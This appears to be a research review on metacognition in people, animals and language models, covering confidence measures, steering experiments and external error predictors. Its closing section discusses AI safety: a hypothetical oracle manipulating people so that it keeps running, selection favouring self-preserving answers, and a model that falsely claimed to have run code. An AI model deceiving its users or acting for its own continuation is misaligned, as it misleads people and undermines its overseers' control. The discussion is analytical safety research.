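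Overconfidence could have the opposite effect and stop people from seeking information when they should. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people made medical diagnoses in stages and could ask for more information. Those given a little knowledge asked less often than those given none (a difference of 15 percentage points) or those given more (22 points). The researchers link this to overconfidence, but what people know also affects what they think they need to ask, so confidence may not be the only cause.

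### Two decisions for one reward

Confidence can also affect how much effort people put into the next step. In *Confidence Is the Bridge between Multi-stage Decisions* (van den Berg, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2016), people judged whether dots were moving left or right, then whether a second set was moving up or down. They earned points only if both answers were right and got no feedback until the end. They could view each display for as long as they wanted. Three people completed nine sessions, with about 5,500 trials each.

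Participants took longer over the second decision, and were more accurate, when they were probably more confident in the first. The researchers modelled each decision as adding up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold. The threshold for the second decision was higher when confidence in the first was higher.

Working harder on the second decision after getting the first right makes sense here, because the reward depends on both. Suppose another half-second of looking would raise accuracy on the second decision from 80% to 90%. If the first answer is certainly right, the chance of a reward rises by 10 percentage points. If the first answer was a coin toss, it rises by only 5, which may not be worth the time. Someone who couldn't tell good first answers from bad ones would spend too long on the second decision when the first was probably wrong, and too little time when it was probably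 right. An experimenter who examined only the first decision would miss this problem.

The strength of motion in the first display affected the second decision, even though the researchers had chosen the two strengths independently and at random. This effect did not appear between the end of one trial and the start of the next, when the decisions were not linked. Both findings count against the alternative explanation that attention drifts, so that a careless first answer tends to come before a careless second one.

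Because motion strength was chosen at random, the results show that the first display influenced the second decision, but it is an inference that confidence carried this influence. Van den Berg and colleagues didn't ask for a confidence rating between the two decisions, because it would have interrupted the sequence. Instead, they estimated confidence from similar trials with only one decision. This method explained 46% to 68% of the variation in each person's actual ratings. Estimated confidence predicted the second threshold better than motion strength did for two people, and slightly worse for the third.

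### Changing one's mind

Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making*, scanned the brains of 34 people while they compared two circles that differed in size by 0.75% to 6%. Participants saw the circles for one second, said which was larger and rated their confidence from 1 to 50. They then saw the same circles and answered again, with no feedback in between.

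The researchers split the trials at each level of difficulty into high and low confidence. People changed their answer on 12.0% of the high-confidence trials and 20.5% of the low-confidence ones. After controlling for difficulty and whether the first answer was right, the odds of switching were about a third lower for each standard deviation increase in confidence. People therefore tended to keep their confident answers, even wrong ones.

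Nanjo and Aguilar-Lleyda conclude that confidence influences the second decision independently of the evidence. But perceptual noise could produce the same pattern. If the first look happened to give weak evidence, a person would be less confident, and a second look would overturn the answer more easily. This would happen even if people added the evidence from both looks and never consulted their confidence. Controlling for the actual difference between the circles doesn't remove this possibility.

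In the 32 people whose scans the researchers could analyse, activity in the anterior part of the medial prefrontal cortex rose with confidence in the first decision. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, further back in the same region, was more active when people switched their answer. The pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, which lies between them, showed both effects, and modelling of how activity spreads supported it as the link between the other two.

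If monitoring and its use depend on different regions, someone could have accurate confidence but fail to act on it. However, the connectivity model included only these three regions, and most switches were also corrections of errors, so the scans can't distinguish a deliberate change of mind from the detection of a mistake. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (2025), by contrast, reports that activity related to confidence and to changes of mind overlapped in several regions, based on recordings from inside the brains of people with epilepsy. A postdecisional model could reproduce both.

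A better test changes confidence without changing accuracy. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage and colleagues (2020) used the fact that confidence depends more on evidence for the chosen answer than on evidence against it. By adjusting the display, they raised confidence slightly in 28 people (effect size 0.21), with no detectable change in accuracy or response time. People whose confidence rose more also showed a larger drop in how often they changed their minds (r = −0.69).

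This is some of the best evidence that confidence itself affects what people do next. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers controlled the display but not how strongly each person responded to it. Someone who gives extra weight to evidence for their own choice might become more confident and less willing to change their mind, without one causing the other. The experiment also raised overall confidence, so it concerns metacognitive bias more than sensitivity.

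### Using reminders instead of memory

People also use their confidence to decide whether to rely on memory. *Intention offloading* (Sachdeva and Gilbert, 2024) uses a task in which participants can earn 10 points for each item they remember unaided or accept an offer of 1 to 9 points per item with reminders. Accuracy is about 50% without reminders and close to 100% with them. Someone who remembers 65% of items unaided earns 6.5 points per item on average, so they should take reminders when the offer is 7 or more.

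Gilbert and colleagues (2020) found that people chose reminders too often, even when they would have earned more by relying on memory. This bias was stronger in people who underestimated their memory. Kirk and colleagues later found a correlation of −0.34 between the bias and people's confidence in their memory.

Mistaken beliefs may reduce earnings only slightly in this task. Suppose the person who remembers 65% of items thinks they remember only 45%, and therefore also takes reminders when the offer is 5 or 6. If each of the nine offers came up once, they would earn 61 points on average instead of 63. This person would look badly miscalibrated on a questionnaire but would earn only about 3% less.

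Sachdeva and Gilbert tested whether confidence in perception also predicts the use of reminders. Among 138 people, those with lower confidence on two visual tasks set reminders more often, but confidence was not related to their bias towards setting more or fewer reminders than the best strategy. A staircase had equalised accuracy on the visual tasks, but confidence still reflected real differences in ability, so people with lower confidence may have set more reminders partly because they needed them. All these findings are correlations between people, and they concern a general belief about one's memory, not the ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

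### Changing the monitoring itself

Few experiments change how well people monitor themselves and then examine a decision that depends on that monitoring. *Frontopolar theta oscillations link metacognition with prospective decision making* (Soutschek, Moisa and colleagues, 2021) reports one, which Kapetaniou and colleagues later followed up. In 37 people, metacognition about choices between money now and money later was better with theta stimulation than with sham stimulation or a faster control rhythm.

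The same people could also commit to a future choice in advance. For example, they could commit to receiving 10 Swiss francs in 68 days, or wait 28 days and then choose between 7 francs at once and 10 francs 40 days later. Suppose someone's discount rate, k in the formula for delayed money, is 0.012. Today they value the 7 francs at 5.2 and the 10 francs at 5.5, so they prefer the 10. After 28 days, they would value the 7 francs at 7 and the 10 francs at only 6.8, so they would switch to the 7. Someone who foresees this switch can prevent it by committing to the 10 francs now.

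With theta stimulation, people's willingness to commit followed this risk more closely than under sham stimulation. The confidence interval barely excluded zero (0.04 to 6.24), and theta beat the control rhythm only when people currently preferred the larger reward. Those whose metacognition improved most also showed the largest change in their commitments (r = 0.56), but this may be because some people respond more to electrical stimulation. Kapetaniou and colleagues later found worse metacognition with a stronger theta current. The result is promising evidence of a link between metacognition and planning, but it needs to be replicated.

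When researchers directly impaired animals' use of confidence, the animals were worse off even though their accuracy stayed intact. When Lak and colleagues silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, the rats stopped waiting for water sooner after correct choices, missing water that was on its way, and wasted time by waiting longer after errors. Cai and colleagues' monkeys likewise gave up on more of their correct answers after magnetic pulses.

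The rats probably earned only slightly less water when their waiting times lost most of their link to confidence, even though the task was built around confidence. Suppose a rat is 90% sure of half its choices and 60% sure of the other half. With the values used earlier in Lak and colleagues' formula, it should wait 6.6 seconds after the first kind and 3.9 seconds after the second. If it used the same two waiting times at random, it would get water on 71.8% of trials instead of 72.2%, and its average wait would rise from 2.2 to 2.4 seconds. Over a whole session, it would earn about 2% less water per hour.

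No published experiment appears to have impaired people's metacognitive sensitivity, confirmed that they could still do the individual steps, and then measured their performance on a long task. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* (2024) notes a similar gap in research on distorted confidence. Underconfidence might lead people to search for too much information, and overconfidence might lead them to keep wrong answers, but there is little direct evidence of either.

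We expect the largest losses on long tasks, because unnoticed errors accumulate. Suppose a job has 20 steps, a person gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. Someone who never notices an error will succeed 36% of the time. Someone who notices and fixes 80% of their errors will end up with 99% of steps right and succeed 82% of the time. On a test of single steps with no chance to correct them, both would score 95%.

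Performance suffers less from failed self-monitoring when errors become obvious anyway. A carpenter who doesn't notice mismeasuring a shelf will still find out when it doesn't fit. Self-monitoring matters most when nothing else would reveal the mistake in time to fix it.

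## Do accuracy and self-monitoring come apart in language models?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, allow some experiments that nobody could run on people or monkeys. A researcher can ask a model a question, then ask it again in a new conversation where the model has no memory of the first. This solves the problem with the opt-out tests used on animals, because the model can first answer every question and then get the same questions with the option to skip them. Researchers can also record and change what happens inside many models. So far, though, most researchers have only measured how well models judge their own answers.

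### Three things that researchers call confidence

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before writing each one, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, it might give option A 70%, B 15%, C 10% and D 5%, and answer A. Many researchers treat that 70%, called the answer probability, as the model's confidence. For longer answers, they average the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities.

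Another measure is stated confidence, where the researcher asks the model how sure it is and it writes something like "90%". For a third measure, researchers fit a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) to predict whether an answer will be right.

Stated confidence is the only one of these measures that requires the model to judge its own answer. Answer probability is the strength of the evidence for the choice, as confidence is in Fleming and Daw's first-order model, and the language model doesn't have to examine it. A successful probe shows that the language model's activations contain information about accuracy, but the model may never use it. Even stated confidence may partly reflect habits of phrasing learned from human writing.

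These measures often disagree. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with answer probability in 30 models on eight tasks with fixed answer options. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. One reason is that many models give nearly every answer a score close to the top of the scale, so the scores vary too little to correlate strongly with answer probability.

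In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found higher correlations, about 0.3 to 0.4, in four larger models. In one of them, Google's Gemma 3 27B, they also fitted probes to the activations just before the answer. The probes explained 58% of the variation in answer probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. Most of the variation they explained in each measure was unrelated to the other measure. The two measures therefore seem to draw on partly different information inside the model, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

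### Measuring efficiency in language models

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) is the closest match to the human experiments. It tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three two-choice tasks, with 10,000 to 20,000 sentences in each. Depending on the task, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, or whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

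The models' M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, and the healthy volunteers in Fleming and colleagues' dot task averaged 0.88. This comparison doesn't show that models are nearly as good as people at judging themselves, because some sentences are much harder to classify than others, and mixed difficulty inflates the M-ratio.

The study also shows why it matters to correct for performance. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the M-ratio did not differ reliably between tasks, but the area under the type 2 ROC curve did. Across all nine combinations of model and task, the area correlated at 0.9 with d′. Mistral on the speech task had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek on the positive-or-negative task, but a smaller area. Much research on AI reports only the area, so its comparisons between tasks may mostly reflect how hard the tasks were.

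Most questions people ask chatbots are not two-choice questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, put 8,000 open trivia and search questions to four small models at seven settings each, for 224,000 answers, and used answer probability as the measure of confidence. An earlier version of the study used the M-ratio, but Cacioli dropped it because d′ is calculated from choices between two kinds of stimulus, and open questions offer no such choice. The earlier version had treated correct and incorrect answers as the two kinds. d′ and meta-d′ therefore came from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio had to be close to 1 however informative the confidence was.

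The replacement is a measure from information theory:

metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before the confidence is known, and I is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. A score of 0 means confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Ann would score about 0.26 and Ben almost 0.

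| Model | Accuracy, trivia | Metacognitive information, trivia | Metacognitive information, search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base version | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B, tuned to follow instructions | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 |

This is better read as a measure of sensitivity than of efficiency, which is what Cacioli calls it. It doesn't correct for how hard the questions are, and it ranks the four models in the same order as the area under the type 2 ROC curve does.

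Earlier versions of the study also reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, but this finding did not hold after the scoring was corrected. The automatic scorer had rejected many answers that gave the right name inside a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers but only 26% of another's. After the correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information was −0.80 for trivia and 0 for search questions. With only four models, a correlation at least as strong as 0.80, in either direction, arises by chance one time in three. We therefore can't tell from this study whether more accurate models are generally better or worse at judging themselves.

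The study's results within each model are more informative. In all four, confidence was least informative about accuracy on science and technology questions. In Gemma, metacognitive information was 0.079 for those questions and 0.275 for popular culture. People's metacognition also varies between domains, but in a language model this may simply be because some subjects contain more tempting wrong answers.

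Cacioli also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model writes something other than the most likely token. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the accuracy of all four models, but metacognitive information changed by at most 0.027 in three of them. In the fourth, the base version of Llama-3, confidence became more informative as accuracy fell.

Raising a language model's temperature harms its performance but spares its metacognition. This dissociation doesn't require two systems. At a higher temperature, the model writes more answers to which it gave a low probability. These answers are often wrong, and their low probability marks them as doubtful without any separate check. The dissociation that matters most here is the opposite one, where a change harms metacognition and spares performance.

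### Information lost in the report

The way researchers ask for a model's confidence can also make its answer less informative. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. Gemini gave a rating of 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

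When Dai and Wang used a scale from 0 to 20 instead, accuracy stayed about the same but confidence became more informative. The M-ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 in GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 in Llama-4-Maverick. The exact ratios are doubtful, because Dai and Wang calculated d′ from confidence and correctness, the method Cacioli abandoned. But meta-d′ also rose in every model, so the improvement probably isn't an artefact of dividing by d′.

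In a person, this would be noise in reporting confidence rather than in reading out the evidence. Offering someone fewer options on a questionnaire does not give them more insight. A low score for stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information about its own errors.

### Are more accurate models worse at judging themselves?

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether accuracy and self-monitoring can vary independently in 20 language models, using 524 questions across six kinds of task. In five of the tasks, the model gave an answer and then chose to keep or withdraw it. The score is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn.

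Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and sensitivity was 0.16, which suggests no relationship rather than the largely inverted rankings the study describes. Some models do fit that description. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for sensitivity, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth and second. Cacioli also cites the trivia study as independent support for the inversion, but the corrected scoring removed the cited finding.

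Some of the sensitivity scores depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, with an average difference of 39 percentage points between wrong and right answers. The average would be 26 points without one task, where the difference was 93 points. According to the published accuracy, Sonnet made only two errors on that task's 88 questions.

The score also mixes sensitivity with bias. Five models kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong, and DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90%, although every answer it gave on four of the tasks was right. Such models may have confidence that tracks whether their answers are right, but a very low or very high threshold for keeping an answer. We can't determine this from their choices to keep or withdraw answers, just as we learn little about what a monkey can distinguish if it always bets high.

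Other studies differ on whether newer models are better at self-monitoring. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, found an area under the type 2 ROC of 0.876 at an accuracy of 93.5%. In an exploratory comparison of GPT models, the newer or stronger ones were not necessarily better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, found that scores rose significantly with release date across 17 models. Ackerman scored how models acted on their uncertainty rather than the confidence ratings they gave, which may explain part of the difference.

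The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes a clearer separation between performance and self-assessment. Letting a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers can raise its accuracy while making its confidence less informative. A long argument may make any conclusion look well supported. Because both changes occur in the same model, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of models that differ in size, training and much else.

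The four models in the trivia study date from 2024 and were small even then. The battery included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest public models in early 2026, but developers had released considerably more capable ones by late 2026. No published comparison of this kind seems to cover those newer models yet.

### Do models act on their confidence?

Informative confidence improves performance only if the model uses it. Kumaran and colleagues first required GPT-4o to answer all of 1,000 four-option questions, and it got 63.7% right. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain, and advised the model to choose it unless one answer was clearly correct. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

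The probability GPT-4o gave its answer in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second much better than the question's difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. But about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been correct, assuming it would otherwise have given the same answers as in the first round.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a technique known as activation steering. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and calculated the average difference in activations between the two sets. Then they added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 new questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. With the strongest push towards low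 confidence it abstained on 66.5%, and with the strongest push towards high confidence it abstained on 7.0%.

Steering clearly changed the model's behaviour, but it is less clear that it did so by changing the model's confidence. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Their steering may therefore have pushed the model directly towards or away from the "abstain" option. They estimated that a shift in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, but they measured that shift with the same two probabilities. Since the model chose the option with the highest probability, this measure of confidence is almost a measure of the choice it is meant to explain.

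Kumaran and colleagues' evidence from stated confidence avoids this problem. In a separate conversation, each model saw its earlier answer and rated how likely that answer was to be right. These ratings were worse than answer probability at separating right from wrong answers, yet they helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for answer probability. This suggests that abstention depends on more than the strength of the evidence for the chosen option. The researchers consider the result consistent with Fleming and Daw's second-order model but not proof of it.

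Ackerman tested whether models use their confidence without any mention of it. In the Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate each answer 50 questions, and the model learns how well the teammate did. For each new question, the model decides whether to answer or hand over to the teammate. Models tended to hand over questions they had been less certain about, but the relationship was weak. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, the highest correlations were only about 0.3 to 0.5. Models also relied heavily on those signs when deciding.

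In the Second Chance Game, the model is told that its previous answer was wrong but isn't shown that answer. To avoid repeating the mistake, it has to work out what it would have said. Some models changed their answers more often in this game than when they were told only that their response had been lost. They could have done this by answering at random or picking something implausible, but Ackerman could rule out such strategies on both sets of questions for three models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Success in one game didn't predict success in the other very well, so predicting one's own answer may be a different skill from judging whether it is right.

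### Errors in the middle of a solution

Self-monitoring should matter most in long tasks. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solve mathematics problems step by step. After every step, the model gave confidence ratings for that step and for the whole solution so far. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then located the first mistake. It found the exact step in 85 of 100 solutions with known errors.

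The four models' stated confidence hardly reflected their mistakes. At the step containing the first error, their average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Later steps are more likely to be wrong regardless of confidence, so Theron compared steps at the same position. In that comparison, confidence distinguished wrong steps from correct ones at or barely above chance, with an area under the curve between 0.50 and 0.56.

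Theron then replaced the model's confidence after a faulty step with either 95% or 10% and let the model continue. The table shows how often each model reached the right final answer, along with the results of the same change after a sound step.

| Model | Faulty step, marked 95% | Faulty step, marked 10% | Sound step, marked 95% | Sound step, marked 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
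| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

A low number made every model more likely to recover from its mistake, even though it contained no hint about what was wrong. These models can therefore act on doubt but don't express it at the right moment. However, doubt about a sound step led them to abandon good work. For Llama, marking a step as doubtful gains 10.2 percentage points if the step is faulty and loses 13.0 if it is sound, so it pays only if the fraction of marked steps that are faulty is above

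13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56%.

A model whose confidence is close to chance can't choose steps that well, so acting on its own doubts would probably make it worse.

The results may not apply to larger models or to those trained to reason at length. Theron also tested only the confidence that models stated while solving a problem. The models might have detected more errors if they had reread their work afterwards, and their token probabilities might have reflected mistakes that the stated numbers did not.

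After a person takes a step, more evidence about it can still arrive, but a language model gets more evidence only if it writes or reads something more. This may be one reason these models rate a faulty step almost as highly as a sound one.

### Has anyone removed a model's confidence signal?

A researcher could test whether accuracy depends on self-monitoring by disabling whatever a model uses to judge its answers, requiring it to answer every question, and checking whether it gets fewer right. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, although several teams have run similar ones.

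Kumaran and colleagues steered a model's internal confidence but recorded accuracy only on the questions it chose to answer. Accuracy fell from 59.2% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 53.7% with the strongest push towards high confidence. We would expect this drop when a model attempts many more doubtful questions, so it doesn't show whether steering affected the answers. Steering the model when it had no option to abstain could have shown this. Even then, raising or lowering confidence on every question would mainly change bias, not sensitivity.

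*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an intervention better suited to removing sensitivity. The researchers replaced the activations at certain points in the text with their average over many questions, which erases information specific to the current question. They did this after the model had written its answer, so accuracy could not change, and the experiment tests only what a confidence report depends on.

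In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), researchers suppressed 20 of a model's internal features, which are patterns of activation linked to particular meanings. The model almost completely stopped expressing uncertainty and made unqualified assertions instead. Its score fell from 99% to 0%, but the task was to express possibility where appropriate, so a model that stopped expressing uncertainty would necessarily fail. Zhang and colleagues also tried prompts that didn't ask for a confidence score, but this removes only the report and leaves any internal signal in place.

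Adding self-monitoring without changing accuracy has proved easier. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. On topics left out of the training, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.73 for the trained models, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the untrained models stated. Part of the gain may come from measuring the trained models' confidence with a probe instead of asking them to state it.

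The training adjusted only a small add-on and the probe. With the add-on switched on, the model can no longer answer questions, so the answers come from the original model and their accuracy can't change. Carpenter and colleagues had hoped to get this result by training people, but here the separation is built into the design. Engineers can therefore build a monitor that the model doesn't use to answer questions, but this doesn't show that whatever self-monitoring the original model had was separate from its ability to answer.

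The add-on's confidence followed accuracy on questions like those in its training, but on less familiar ones it mostly followed consistency, meaning how far the model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was therefore far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. Fleming and Daw's second-order model predicts this kind of failure when confidence and decision share their errors.

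## Can self-monitoring be left out of a capable system, or done from outside?

Some people who work on AI safety want capable systems to lack part of their self-monitoring. A system that represents itself as something whose answers affect people can choose its answers for their effects. If it were asked for a cure for cancer, it might give whatever answer makes people keep it running. A system with no representation of itself could not plan this, however much medicine it knew.

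Another, more practical reason to monitor a system from outside is that its own account may be false. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a language model that said it had run some code when it had not, and repeated this when the user asked. Many overseers therefore give the conversation to a second model to judge. How well that works depends on how much of the information about a system's errors is available from outside it.

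### An oracle with no concept of "me"

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes proposed an oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, with no concept of itself. It would learn by predicting missing pieces of data from the internet, much as the early language model GPT-2 learned to predict text. It would build a detailed model of the world, but that model would have no special entry for the oracle, its parts or its effects. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project was using that machine, but it would not identify the project as itself.

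Operators could not address such an oracle as "you", so they would have it search its world-model for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer in the next ten years. They would then read the cure from that scenario. Once the oracle became famous, its scenarios might start to include the oracle itself, so Byrnes suggests asking for scenarios in which the discoverers have no access to AI.

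Programmers might keep a system from modeling itself by labeling some variables as part of the world-model and others as information about the computation, and blocking any mixing of the two. Byrnes argued that such a system would not manipulate or deceive people or try to preserve itself. However, a human would have to carry out its ideas. Its developers also couldn't use reinforcement learning, because rewarding a system for the results of its actions gives it a special representation of those actions.

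One commenter replied that nobody could tell in advance whether a trained system would be self-unaware. A system that affects the world will often predict it better if it represents that fact, so training could produce the representation without anyone asking for it. Byrnes partly conceded this. His example of a safe system had been an ideal computer that searches for the program that best predicts its data. In a correction, he accepted that the winning program might represent itself even if the search does not. He also withdrew his claim that any fixed computation from input to output is self-unaware.

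Another commenter thought it would be enough to keep information about the system out of its data, but doubted anyone could do this. The commenter had worked at a company that stripped personal details from customer records, and staff there could still narrow any customer down to about three people. Byrnes agreed that cleaning the data would be very hard, and preferred to block the system's access to information about its own operations.

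The same commenter pointed out that evolution has no self-knowledge, yet it produces organisms that preserve themselves. Similarly, if people keep running the oracles whose answers please them and shut down the rest, the remaining oracles may be biased towards answers that keep them running, even though none of them planned it. Byrnes replied that such a bias is much easier to control than a plan made with foresight. That seems right, but it weakens the original claim, because removing the concept of "me" would prevent planned manipulation but not manipulation that arises through selection.

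Byrnes called the proposal preliminary brainstorming, and developers have since done the opposite. They train GPT-2's successors to act as assistants that refer to themselves as "I", and they use a lot of reinforcement learning.

### Four things a designer could remove

Byrnes's oracle would have no concept of itself, but it would still assign a probability to each scenario. Its operators would use these probabilities to reject far-fetched scenarios. Removing self-knowledge is therefore different from removing uncertainty. A designer could remove the confidence report, the internal signal of uncertainty, the system's knowledge that it is a particular system, or the use of confidence to guide what it does next.

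The human evidence applies most directly to reporting confidence. Brain damage and magnetic pulses have sometimes made people's confidence ratings less informative with no detectable loss of accuracy, and noise in the step that turns an internal signal into a rating is enough to explain this. A system that answers single questions should therefore work without reporting its confidence, but people would find it harder to decide whether to trust its answers.

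An internal signal of uncertainty is much harder to remove, because the answer may depend on it. In Fleming and Daw's first-order model, the sign of the evidence gives the answer and its strength gives the confidence. A designer could discard the strength once the system had answered, but a system that combines several pieces of evidence needs the strength of each to weigh them properly. A language model likewise chooses its next word by calculating a probability for every possible one.

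No experiment on people has removed this signal and left performance intact. The seven patients with anterior prefrontal damage still had an M-ratio of 0.46 on the dot task, so their confidence ratings kept some of the information. The damage may have affected only a second copy of the evidence or the step that reads it out.

There is almost no evidence from people about removing a system's knowledge that it is a particular system. The people who rated their confidence in these experiments knew who they were and that the answers were theirs. The researchers did not try to remove this knowledge or test whether damage or stimulation had changed it. The rats that waited longer for water after correct choices tracked their own performance, but their behaviour did not require a concept of self. A system might therefore track its errors without any concept of "me", and a system with that concept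 might still judge its errors badly. The dissociations between confidence and accuracy support neither Byrnes's proposal nor the objections to it.

The evidence suggests that leaving out the use of confidence is risky. Rats whose waiting times no longer depended on their confidence probably lost little water, but the losses should be much larger in long tasks. A system that never acts on its own doubts will not abstain, check its work or ask for help unless something else prompts it to, so an external monitor would have to provide those prompts.

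### Can a model predict its own errors better than another model can?

An external monitor loses nothing compared with self-monitoring if the system has no privileged access, meaning information about its own state that it can use but an outside observer lacks. Researchers usually test for privileged access by training two models on the same facts about one of them and comparing how well each predicts that model's behaviour. In 2024, Binder and colleagues found that models trained this way predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, but that the advantage was often limited to simple tasks and did not consistently extend to unfamiliar ones.

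In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from an exam question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. This is a different task from predicting what Llama would answer. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama 78.2%.

This tie is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama gets 78.3% of such questions right, so always predicting success would score about as well as either model did. This measure alone can't rule out that the two models tied because neither had learned to predict Llama's errors.

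When the models could also see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both its own answers and Llama's. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of the exam questions right. It could often recognise a wrong answer because it had learned the right one.

Their more impressive result comes from a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which they trained on records of what eight models had answered and whether each answer was right. When predicting whether its own answers were right, it had an area under the ROC curve of 0.867, compared with 0.835 when it was trained only on its own record.

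For Llama3-70B's answers, the general predictor reached 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own judgments. This comparison favors the predictor because Llama had no training in the task. Qwen3-32B, a newer model that was not in the training records, provides a more informative comparison. It was also untrained in the task, but its own judgments reached 0.861, close to the general predictor's 0.877. An external predictor has the largest advantage over models that judge their own answers badly, and it may add much less if newer models judge theirs well.

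In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that ties like these can hide privileged access. They fitted probes to the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, taken at the end of a question, before any answer. On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations in most cases predicted its success no better than another model's did. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe on another model's activations could do well by picking up signs that this other model was about to fail.

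They then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had the advantage on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but had no advantage on mathematics. This makes sense if success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised, while any model can judge the difficulty of a mathematics problem from its text.

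The advantage on factual questions was small. In a version of the analysis that added a larger rival model, the biggest average gain raised the area only from about 0.50 to 0.53. The test also favours the model's own activations, because it uses only questions where one model succeeds and the other fails. On these questions, any sign that the other model will succeed is a sign that the first will fail, but the probe had learned the opposite from the full set, where the two usually agree. The result is still evidence that activations contain some information specific to each model. But a monitor in everyday use would face the full range of questions, where another model's activations did about as well.

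*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested predictions about a much wider range of behaviour. The researchers looked for odd responses to ordinary prompts, edited the prompts and measured what changed. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30.

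Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of such edits, both on themselves and on each other, using 23,944 examples each time. Models trained to predict the other model did as well as those trained to predict themselves. All four trained predictors came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an advantage in predicting oneself might appear only with more training. Other researchers had found such an advantage with the same pair of models in a narrower task, predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their own answer.

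Byrnes would allow his oracle the kind of knowledge that an outsider can match. The oracle could study the AI project in Mexico from the same evidence as anyone else. The tests don't show whether a model also represents that project as itself, so we can't tell from them whether it is self-unaware in Byrnes's sense.

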